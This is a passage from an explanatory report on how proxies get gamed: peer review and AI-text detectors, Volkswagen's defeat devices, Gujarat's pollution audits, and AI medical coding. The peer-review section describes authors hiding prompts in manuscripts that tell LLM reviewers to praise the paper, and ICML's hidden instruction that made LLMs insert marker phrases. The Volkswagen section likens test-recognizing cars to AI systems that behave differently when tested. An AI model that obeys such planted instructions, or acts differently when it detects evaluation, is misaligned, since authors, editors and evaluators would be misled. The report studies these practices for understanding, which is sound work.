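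Reading only visible text removes the advantage of hidden text, while the second ticket gives every applicant the advantage of good writing. An employer could use both but should remove hidden text first. Otherwise its own LLM might copy hidden skills into the visible text of the new version, where a search for hidden text wouldn't find them. The second ticket might also reduce self-preference, since every applicant would have a version in the style of the employer's LLM, but Cohen and colleagues' test with Resume Matcher doesn't show whether it would.

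Neither defense can tell whether a visible claim is true. An applicant who openly lists a skill they lack passes through both unchanged.

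## Scientific papers, peer review and AI-text detectors

Scientific journals and conferences choose what to publish through *peer review*, in which researchers, usually unpaid, read each other's manuscripts and advise the editors. A polished manuscript used to be a sign that its authors had put time into the work, and a detailed review was a sign that the reviewer had read the paper. LLMs can now write both, so editors have to check reviewers as well as authors.

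### Growth in papers and in AI writing

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. It tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people, according to Verma (2026), *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*. Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to figures the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) collected while rewriting its own rules. AI writing is only one cause. ICLR notes that much of the growth in machine learning research came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the work.

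The most detailed measurements come from the management journal Organization Science. For *More Versus Better* (2026), Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, who are editors there, analyzed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to early 2026. They ran the papers' abstracts through the commercial detector Pangram, which scores each text on how much AI writing it seems to contain. Nearly all the abstracts from before ChatGPT's release scored as human.

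Submissions rose 42% between 2022–2023 and 2024–2025. Papers with some AI writing more than account for the increase, because the number with little or no AI writing fell. By February 2026, papers with some AI writing were the majority. Some authors would have written the same papers without AI, so this doesn't prove that AI caused all the growth. But the growth was stronger where publishing is rewarded. Gartenberg and colleagues compared two groups of 48 similar business schools. After a 2005 ranking began counting papers, the first group had increased its publishing more than the second. After ChatGPT's release, annual submissions per school rose by about one paper more in the first group than in the second, and the extra papers were ones with AI writing.

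| AI writing in the abstract (Pangram score) | Submissions since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with a little AI writing did as well as papers with none, and papers with a lot did much worse. But when the researchers compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer predicted the verdict. So the difference may exist because people with weaker papers use AI more, not because AI made the papers worse. The study also reports that abstracts have become much harder to read since ChatGPT was released, but its main measure is based only on the length of words and sentences.

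More than 30% of the journal's recent reviews show some AI writing. The researchers compared reviews of the same paper, allowing for each reviewer's habits, and found that AI-written ones covered theory more and data less. These reviews had no detectable effect on which papers the editors rejected. Nearly all of the journal's published abstracts still score below 15% for AI writing. The main harm so far is therefore the extra work for editors. The journal has increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60, and some deputies handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

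Reviewers at ICLR seem to have automated more of their writing than authors have. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) quotes Pangram's own analysis of 19,000 papers and 70,000 reviews, which classed 21% of the reviews as entirely AI-generated but only 9% of the papers as more than half AI text.

### Hidden prompts from authors

When a reviewer gives a paper to an LLM, the author can try to influence the review by hiding instructions in the text. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were doing this with white or microscopic text, much as some job applicants do in résumés. The papers were on arXiv, a public server where researchers post their work, often before peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such papers. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The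 other three specified which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

Eighteen papers is a tiny number for arXiv, but authors could have hidden a prompt in the version they sent to reviewers and removed it before posting the paper. It is also unclear how well the prompts worked. Lin cites an earlier experiment in which injected text raised LLMs' average review score from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own test, the prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked the LLM for critical comments.

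One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin disagrees, arguing that a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by telling the LLM to review a different paper. The prompts Lin found all favored the author.

### A trap for reviewers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set a trap of the neutral kind in 2026. ICML had two policies for reviewers. Policy A banned LLMs entirely, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had asked for it or said they would accept either policy.

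The organizers then put an invisible instruction in every paper, telling any LLM that read it to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the phrases appeared in 795 reviews by 506 Policy A reviewers, about 1% of all reviews.

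ICML rejected 497 papers as a result. Every paper submitted to ICML must have a nominated "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other people's work in return. The 497 papers belonged to 398 of these reviewers, and the other 108 people caught were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration. *The Rise of AI Arbitrage in the Academic Commons* gives the totals of 506 reviewers and 497 papers, which makes it sound as if every reviewer lost a paper. ICML's first announcement made that mistake, and a later update corrected it. ICML's *LLM Policy* had warned that reviewers who broke their assigned policy could have their own submissions rejected. The rejections also affected any coauthors, who may have broken no rule.

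The error checks were unusually strong. A person inspected every flagged review, partly to rule out reviewers who had merely mentioned finding the hidden text. ICML later calculated a probability of 0.0001 that it had wrongly flagged even one Policy A review. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar et al., 2025) had reported no false positives in tests of the underlying method on more than ten thousand reviews. A made-up citation worked especially well as a mark, appearing in 98.6% of LLM-written reviews. Over 94% of marked reviews kept their mark after another LLM paraphrased them.

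The trap missed far more LLM use than it caught. It was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and Agarwal and colleagues expected it to catch only the most careless reviewers, who paste a paper into an LLM and copy out the answer. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the Policy A reviewers who responded to an anonymous survey afterward admitted using an LLM. The 506 people caught would be 22.5% of Policy A reviewers only if the policy had covered about 2,250 of the conference's 17,000 reviewers. The survey also counts milder uses that the trap couldn't detect, such as asking an LLM to explain a proof.

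Dudík also reports a randomized comparison of the two policies on some of the papers. Scores and final decisions were almost the same under both, though Policy B reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer. Since many Policy A reviewers used LLMs anyway, the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the rules than about the effect of using AI in reviews.

### The arithmetic of detection

Most journals have no hidden marks to look for, so they would have to judge the text itself. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, 2,000 of them written by AI. If a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 1,600 AI-written papers and 80 human-written ones, so about one flag in 21 is wrong.

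If authors start running their text through rewriting software and the catch rate falls to 20%, the detector flags 400 AI-written papers and the same 80 human-written ones, so one flag in six is wrong. An honest author's risk of being flagged is still 1%, but a flag is much weaker evidence of guilt, and 1,600 AI-written papers go undetected instead of 400.

If AI wrote only 100 of the 10,000 papers, even the original detector would be wrong in 99 of its 179 flags.

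### Real detectors in 2025 and 2026

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and one open-source model on a large set of human and AI texts. Pangram did best, with almost no false positives or misses. Gartenberg and colleagues report that its false positive rate in these tests was below 0.1% and its miss rate was 0.45% to 3.8%, depending on which model had written the text. At the worst of these rates, the conference in the example would flag 1,924 of its 2,000 AI-written papers and at most eight human-written ones.

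Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram remained largely accurate after a humanizer reworded the text, while the other detectors became less reliable. A fall in the catch rate from 80% to 20% is therefore not inevitable, but their result covers the humanizers of 2025. Constantin reported that humanizers were beating detectors by June 2026, which suggests that newer humanizers may do better.

NeurIPS (2026), another large AI conference, went further and used Pangram to reject papers. It did this only for position papers, which argue for a view. Its rules required people to write these papers themselves and allowed AI only for copyediting. Pangram divides a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words, and the paper's score is the share of passages it classifies as containing AI-generated text. Of 969 submissions, 28.2% scored 100%. For comparison, the organizers ran Pangram on 159 papers from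 a 2022 conference, all written before ChatGPT was released, and none scored 50% or higher.

Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing, but the organizers also had to avoid punishing authors for permitted editing. So they switched to checking passages of about 100 words, so that a few AI sentences would cause less of the paper to be flagged. The share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The stricter test also missed more AI-written papers. Only seven of the ten that ChatGPT had written for the purpose reached 90%.

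NeurIPS rejected 178 papers without the usual right of appeal. Of these, 77 scored at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had a further reason for suspicion, such as an author with another rejected paper. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or left the question blank. For 123 more papers, NeurIPS requested a version history showing that the authors had developed the content themselves. Honest authors who don't keep old drafts would struggle to provide one.

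To see how Pangram treats different uses of AI, the organizers had GPT-5.5 work on ten passages from the 2022 papers. Pangram flagged none of the passages that the model had proofread, restructured or translated. It did flag passages that the model had written, including ones with minor human edits. With only ten passages, the true error rate for any one kind of editing could be as high as a quarter. But a paper can reach 90% only if Pangram flags nearly all its passages, so isolated mistakes would not get it rejected. A paper could be wrongly rejected if its author edited every page in a way that happened to confuse the detector. None of these tests used a humanizer.

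Gartenberg and colleagues advise journals to use detectors only to decide which papers need a closer look, since automatic rejection would encourage gaming. *Flooded Zones Part 1* recommends automatically rejecting papers above a set score and letting authors run the same detector before they submit. That would warn honest authors of a false positive, but it would also let others reword a paper until it passed, as Roblox users did with their messages when they could see which ones the filter had blocked.

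### Limits, videos and penalties

STOC's organizers worried instead that AI tools now make it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them, so a paper can be correct even if its authors can't explain it. Detecting AI text wouldn't help with that, and STOC's rules for 2027 let everyone use LLMs as long as they disclose it. The rules limit each author to five submissions, and all submissions are public and carry the authors' names. An author must also record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work, and according to STOC's instructions, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

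The video is a signal in Spence's sense, because explaining a proof takes much less preparation for someone who understands it. AI may narrow that difference. The rules require a human presenter but allow AI help with making the slides and organizing the talk, and a presenter could read out an explanation that they couldn't defend under questioning. Watching every video once, at 25 minutes each, would take nearly 700 hours, and the rules don't require reviewers to watch any.

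Submissions to STOC more than doubled despite the new rules. The conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC had predicted 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. Reviewers may have received fewer than 1,665, because the list dates from before the video deadline and STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Nobody knows how many papers would have come in under the old rules, but two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew less, by 50% and 66%, so the comparison gives no sign that STOC's rules put many people off. Some of the additional papers may be good, since AI does help people prove theorems.

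A limit per author does little when growth comes from more people submitting. For 2027, ICLR limited each author to 20 papers, a number that fewer than 0.2% of the previous year's authors had exceeded. It also now allows each author only one paper that has no author qualified to review, because such papers use reviewers' time without supplying a reviewer. These papers made up about 20% of submissions in 2026. ICLR rejected a quarter of them without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee. Authors can get around the one-paper limit by adding a qualified person who did none of the work, and ICLR admits that it has created an incentive for such "gift authorships".

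In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that arXiv would ban authors for one year if their submissions contained "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output. After the ban, they may post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted. Dietterich's examples of such evidence included references to papers that don't exist and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note that the data in a table is only illustrative.

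This rule has an advantage over the one ICLR adopted for 2026, under which papers with extensive undisclosed AI use could be rejected, because that rule still required someone to detect the AI use. It is easy to check whether a reference exists, and an honest author is unlikely to include an invented one. The rule is also easy to get around. Authors can do so by checking every reference, which improves the paper, or by just deleting the chatbot's remarks, which doesn't.

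*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and ten on arXiv with unfinished results. Some had blanks or "TBD" where results should be. Others contained notes saying that their figures were placeholders, to be replaced with real measurements before submission. Shah, who had helped design ICML's trap, found the papers with an automated search and checked them by hand, and thinks there are more on arXiv. The notes don't prove that an AI wrote the papers or that anyone meant to deceive. But five months after Dietterich's announcement, neither the threat of a ban nor arXiv's screening had removed even the most obvious cases.

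### Should institutions accept AI help?

The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed to submissions in 2023 after receiving many stories from people who seemed to have pasted its guidelines into a chatbot. Schneier and Sanders use the case in Schneier on Security to argue that institutions can't rely on telling human from machine writing. They think institutions should accept AI assistance, because wealthy people have always been able to pay for help with their writing. They want institutions to concentrate on fraud, such as lying about one's experience or passing off one lobbyist's letters as the opinions of many citizens. They also think institutions should use AI themselves to cope with the volume of text they receive.

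Some conferences are starting to allow or provide AI assistance. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text for 2026 but will allow it for 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). ICLR has given authors access to a Google tool that criticizes drafts before submission. When ICML offered the same tool, 31% of responding authors with experimental results said it had prompted them to run new experiments (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026, *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*). This result is self-reported, but a new experiment is a real improvement, so this kind of assistance isn't gaming.

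The evidence that AI makes publishing fairer is weaker. Editors at Organization Science rejected papers without review much more often when all the authors worked outside English-speaking countries, and heavier AI writing did not narrow the gap. The study could have missed people who used AI lightly to correct their English, since the Pangram detector would classify their papers as human-written.

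Schneier and Sanders are probably too pessimistic about detection in the short run. Pangram's results are good, and Clarkesworld trusted its own screening enough to reopen. It is less clear whether detection will keep working, because most of the evidence comes from authors who had little reason to hide AI writing before conferences began rejecting papers for it.

The number of papers is the harder problem for their argument, because honest AI assistance also increases it and, as Gartenberg and colleagues point out, disclosure doesn't reduce it. AI reviewing might help. Since its 2026 conference, AAAI has given every paper an AI review, without a score, alongside the human reviews. But authors who know what a reviewing tool looks for have a reason to supply it. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) warns that earlier checklists for good science led authors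 to try to look rigorous and neglect work that the checklists didn't reward, such as better theory.

Schneier and Sanders expect that magazines wanting only human writing will have to limit submissions to authors they trust. ICLR's one-paper limit is a mild version of this, and it disadvantages newcomers. ICLR says many of the 2026 papers without a qualified reviewer were excellent, but a newcomer with two such papers can now submit only one.

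## Pollution audits and cars that recognized the test

Instruments can measure what comes out of an exhaust pipe or a chimney, but no regulator can measure every car and factory all the time. Regulators rely on tests that last minutes or days, and treat the results as a proxy for pollution during the rest of the year. The proxy fails if the polluter emits less during the test than at other times, or if the tester reports a false number. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of the first failure, and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provide unusually good evidence about the second.

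### A drive that software could recognize

Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer must test its emissions on rollers in a laboratory, where a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The main city cycle covers 11 miles in about 31 minutes of driving. Because every car follows the same schedule in similar conditions, the results are easy to compare. But the schedule is public, and a car's computer already receives the data it needs to recognize the test. On rollers, for example, the wheels turn for miles while the steering wheel stays still.

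In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen a notice of violation that listed steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure among the signals the cars' software used to recognize an emissions test. When these matched the test, the car ran its emissions controls in full. On the road it weakened them and emitted nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs and help form smog, at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

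The laboratory readings were accurate, so an honest tester with perfect equipment would still have passed the cars. Cheating was also cheap, because software costs almost nothing to copy into another car, while real control of NOx uses extra fuel or a urea solution and can wear out parts. AI systems that behave differently when tested present evaluators with a similar problem.

### How the case came to light

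The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, asked engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from American diesel cars on the road. The engineers proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by team member Thiruvengadam (2019). Thiruvengadam also writes that serendipity played a major role.

In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on set routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx standard and the Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly met it. Both Volkswagens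 passed when tested in a laboratory run by the California Air Resources Board.

Three cars can't show how common a problem is, and a faulty part or hard driving might have explained the gap. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014, but the California regulators retested them and found little improvement. The agencies refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the results. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, Volkswagen then admitted that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests. The EPA's notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States (Automotive Fleet, *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs*, 2015), and Volkswagen later put the worldwide total at about 11 million.

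The road tests exposed the gap, but the carmaker explained it only when regulators threatened to block a year's sales. Regulators could make that threat because they approved each year's models separately.

### Europe's on-road test

Europe's problem went beyond one company's software. ICCT (2014) analyzed 97 road trips by 15 recent diesel cars, totaling more than 6,400 kilometers, and found average NOx emissions of about seven times the EU limit. A car could pass the European laboratory test without recognizing it. The laboratory was always between 20 and 30°C, so a car that weakened its emission controls in cold weather would pass, then pollute heavily through much of the winter.

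Since September 2017, new models have also had to pass a test on public roads with portable instruments. The trip takes 90 to 120 minutes, divided roughly equally between town, country and motorway driving. The driving is much closer to ordinary use than in the laboratory test. Traffic also makes every trip different, so software can't match the trip second by second against a schedule.

The test at first allowed new diesel models to emit 2.1 times the limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometer on the road, or 168 milligrams. The multiple for new models fell to about 1.5 in 2020 and 1.1 in 2023. The European Commission said the allowance accounted for measurement error in portable instruments and gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars. Critics correctly called it a license to exceed the limit, but even the first version would have required a car that emitted seven times the limit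 to cut its emissions by 70%.

Roadside sensors, which measure the exhaust of passing cars, have since found much less NOx from diesels approved under the road test than from earlier ones that met the same limit only in the laboratory. This is better evidence that the newer cars are cleaner than a pass on the road test, because manufacturers can't prepare a car for a sensor it drives past once. The measurements don't show how much of the drop the road test caused, though, because lawsuits and city bans on older diesels also pushed manufacturers to cut emissions.

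The test still has boundaries that a manufacturer can design around. It excludes temperatures below −7°C or above 35°C, high mountains and very aggressive driving. In the harsher conditions it includes, such as frost, the rules divide measured emissions by 1.6, so a car can legally emit 60% more.

The test also misses the effect of short trips, because it includes at least 16 kilometers in town. Suppose a car emits an extra 400 milligrams of NOx while its catalyst warms up. Over 16 kilometers this adds 25 milligrams per kilometer, but on a two-kilometer errand it adds 200, which alone is more than twice the limit. Old cars get less attention too, because Europe's checks on cars in use have mostly stopped at five years or 100,000 kilometers.

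### What counts as a defeat device

EU law bans "defeat devices", which make emissions controls less effective in normal use, but courts disagree about how far the ban goes. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that temperatures below 15°C are normal in Europe, and that software that weakens the controls in cold weather is illegal if it operates for most of the year, even if it protects the engine (Insurance Journal (2022)).

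Volkswagen faced further claims over software that reduced exhaust gas recirculation at temperatures below 10°C. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-666/23* (2025) that a manufacturer remains liable even if a national authority approved the car or the device. National courts may limit compensation to 15% of the purchase price if this adequately covers the buyer's loss. Passing a test therefore doesn't protect a manufacturer from later claims, which raises the expected cost of gaming the test.

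The High Court in London read the ban much more narrowly in July 2026, after a trial of claims by about 1.6 million people against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. It held in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emissions controls work better when it senses that feature. Showing that the controls work less well outside the test isn't enough. The court rejected most of the allegations but ruled against one device in Mercedes cars and another in some Peugeot-Citroën cars. It said a broader definition would have covered more devices, including some in each lead manufacturer's cars, but most of the allegations would still have failed.

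In October the judge refused permission to appeal, so the claimants must ask the Court of Appeal directly (Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026)). Their lawyers intend to do so, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026).

The narrow definition fits what Volkswagen did in the United States. It is much less useful against a car that pollutes least in the conditions laboratories happen to use, because claimants must show the purpose of the design. A regulator can avoid that dispute by testing in more conditions.

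Volkswagen was not a defendant in the London trial, but its former staff still face criminal trials in Germany. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison. The fifth and last major fraud trial was due to begin there in November 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselaffäre* (2026).

### Auditors paid by the factories they judged

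Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution and report to the state's pollution control board. The board could disqualify dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing clients.

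*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. This suggests that auditors often skipped measurements and made up the results.

With the board, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

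- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

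Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, as within the legal limit. They had put 73% of all readings just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would also have clustered just below the limit.

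Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 of every 100 readings as compliant. The new system cut this to about five. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Higher pay alone can't explain the change either. Duflo and colleagues estimate that measuring properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than making up results, while the new system paid only 21,000 more. An auditor would therefore still have earned more by inventing numbers, as long as nobody checked. Reported pollution also jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

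### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, written by the researchers' network, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants combined, which makes the evidence on air seem stronger than it is.

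The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the board's practice of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

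Better auditors could reduce pollution only because the board acted on what they found. But auditors under both systems arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters just for the day, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions during tests. The table compares what each remedy changed.

| Test | Could the polluter predict it? | Did it resemble ordinary use? | Who paid the tester? | Did anyone check the tester? |
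|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory test | yes, second by second | no | the manufacturer, which ran most tests itself | the EPA retested some cars, on the same kind of cycle |
| Europe's road test | only its general form | mostly | the manufacturer | since 2020, authorities have had to test some cars already on sale |
| Gujarat's old audits | yes, by appointment | only if the plant ran as usual that day | the plant | rarely |
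| Gujarat's new audits | yes, but not the repeat visits | the same as before | a central fund | yes, for 20% of readings |

Europe mainly changed the emissions test, while Gujarat mainly changed auditors' incentives. Randomly assigning laboratories would not have caught Volkswagen, because its cars would have produced the same clean result at every honest laboratory. An unpredictable test would have done little in Gujarat as long as auditors could still make up the readings.

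### Whether the reforms lasted

The board approved the new system in 2012 but didn't introduce it until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which had funded the study. The statewide version included random assignment, fixed fees and repeat readings. Software assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor plants can choose them.

At least part of the reform survived. India's national auditor reported in *Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat* (CAG of India, 2022) that the board still assigned auditors every year. It criticized the scheme because the audit reports did not assess how much each industry could pollute and the public could not see the environmental information, but neither criticism concerns false readings. No published follow-up seems to have repeated auditors' measurements as the experiment did, so it is unclear whether the 80% fall in false reporting lasted.

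Gujarat has also begun to rely less on visits. Many factories in Surat now have instruments that send the board live readings of their particulate emissions, so there is no inspection day to prepare for. J-PAL reports that plants in a market for pollution permits based on these readings cut emissions by 20% to 30%. The comparison plants had the same instruments, so the result is evidence for the market rather than for continuous measurement. Plants also now have a reason to tamper with the instruments.

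India's national rules for environmental audits, adopted in August 2025, require random assignment of auditors and let the government ban those who falsify data (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). But they leave fees to later guidelines and do not require any set share of readings to be repeated. An auditor's listed tasks also include audits assigned by the project's owner. If that clause lets owners choose their own auditors for required audits, it would restore the conflict of interest that Gujarat's reform removed.

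## Medical billing software against insurers' claim review

In the United States, doctors and hospitals usually treat a patient first and then bill an insurer. The insurer may be a private company or Medicare, the government program for people 65 and older and some people with disabilities. The insurer can't see how sick the patient was or what the doctor did, so it pays according to codes that the doctor or hospital submits as a proxy for the care the patient needed. Doctors and hospitals now use AI to find codes that pay more, and insurers use it to find claims to reduce or refuse.

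### From a visit to a payment

After a visit, the doctor writes a note. A trained coder or a program turns it into diagnosis codes, for what was wrong, and procedure codes, for what the doctor did. An office visit also gets a level from 1 to 5, based on how long it took or how complex the medical decisions were, and insurers pay more for higher levels.

Insurers often pay a hospital one amount for a stay, based on the patient's *diagnosis-related group*. Many groups have a higher-paying version for patients with complications, so a single extra diagnosis, such as anemia after childbirth, can raise the payment.

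In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the coverage, and the government pays them a monthly amount for each member, with more for members who have more serious diagnoses on record. An insurer can therefore dispute a hospital's diagnoses in one part of its business and profit from extra diagnoses in its Medicare Advantage plans, where the government enforces the rules.

Insurers can intervene at three points. Before some treatments, they require approval (*prior authorization*). When a claim arrives, they can refuse it or pay it at a lower level (*downcoding*). After paying, they can audit the medical records and demand money back.

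### One claim, two sets of software

An AI *scribe* listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note. Other tools search notes and laboratory results for diagnoses the hospital could bill. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*, by GAO, the US government's audit office, cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. Vendors first sold scribes to save doctors time but now increasingly sell them to raise revenue, according to Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) in *Policy brief*.

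Suppose a doctor assesses a patient's stable high blood pressure and stable diabetes and renews a prescription. A hurried note that mentions only the blood pressure supports a Level 3 visit. A scribe's note that also covers the diabetes supports Level 4, because it documents two stable chronic conditions and a prescription decision. If Level 3 pays $100 and Level 4 pays $140, the practice receives $40 more with the scribe's note.

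The insurer's software then compares the doctor with others who have similar patients, finds an unusually high number of Level 4 visits and pays $100. According to Dai and colleagues, in October 2025 Cigna, a large insurer, began automatically lowering many Level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported them.

The practice can appeal, but if an appeal costs $30 in staff time and has a 50% chance of recovering the $40, it loses money on average. If AI can draft the appeal for $2, the practice should appeal every such cut, which gives the insurer a reason to automate its replies.

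Suppose instead that the patient only mentioned the diabetes and the doctor did nothing about it. The diabetes shouldn't count toward the level. But if the scribe lists it as assessed and the doctor signs the note, the insurer receives the same claim as before. More complete recording and inflated coding can therefore look the same until someone compares the note with the visit.

More complete recording makes the codes more accurate, so it isn't gaming. But it still costs the insurer $40 for care that hasn't changed, and insurers set their prices when doctors were leaving things out. Patients may also pay more, through their share of the bill and higher premiums.

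A similar contest occurs in prior authorization. Providers' software fills in requests and writes justifications, while insurers' software sorts the requests and helps staff decide on them. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), based on a workshop with both sides, describes "bot wars" in which automated exchanges multiply. Each round of a request costs insurers an estimated $40 to $50 and providers $20 to $30. AI may lower the cost of each round, but the institute found no evidence that it has lowered the system's overall cost.

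### Do scribes raise the level of visits?

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco studied 1,565 of the university's physicians. Each week, those who adopted an AI scribe billed 1.81 more relative value units, a standard measure of medical work, and saw 0.8 more patients, an increase of 2.8%. The extra units were worth about $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's prices, according to *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, from Becker's Physician Leadership. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase in units came from additional care and how much from fuller recording or coding.

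Insurers did not deny a larger share of the adopters' claims, which UCSF took as a sign that the notes met insurers' standards. This is weak evidence that the codes were right, since an insurer that sees only the claim can't spot an inflated note. The data also end in April 2025, before Cigna's policy began.

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) found a larger effect at another academic health network. Its doctors got access to Abridge's scribe at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Access raised billed work by about 20%. Doctors saw five or six more patients a month and billed about three more Level 4 or 5 visits.

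Aslim and colleagues conclude that the additional high-level visits reflect care that doctors gave, because the scribe captures each visit more completely. But more complete notes can also raise a visit's level without any change in care. The increase may not mean that visits became more complex, because three of the five or six extra visits were high-level, and a share of 50% to 60% is ordinary for large health systems. Abridge gave the researchers administrative support.

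In *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, the data company Trilliant Health looked at six health systems that had adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at Level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for existing patients, to between 53% and 73%, and by 12 to 20 points for new patients. Trilliant thinks fraud is an unlikely explanation, but its data don't establish the cause because the study had no comparison group, most adoption came late in the period, and the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021.

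Vendors report larger gains than UCSF did. In a study cited by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, one vendor put the extra revenue at $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year, which is four times UCSF's estimate.

According to Advisory Board (2026), the institute's director, Caroline Pearson, said insurers, providers and investors had privately agreed that scribes were raising coded severity. But she told Axios that good data for 2025 were still lacking. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health plan to use Medicare claims to separate the effect of seeing more patients from the effect of more intensive coding.

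### The insurers' evidence on hospital stays

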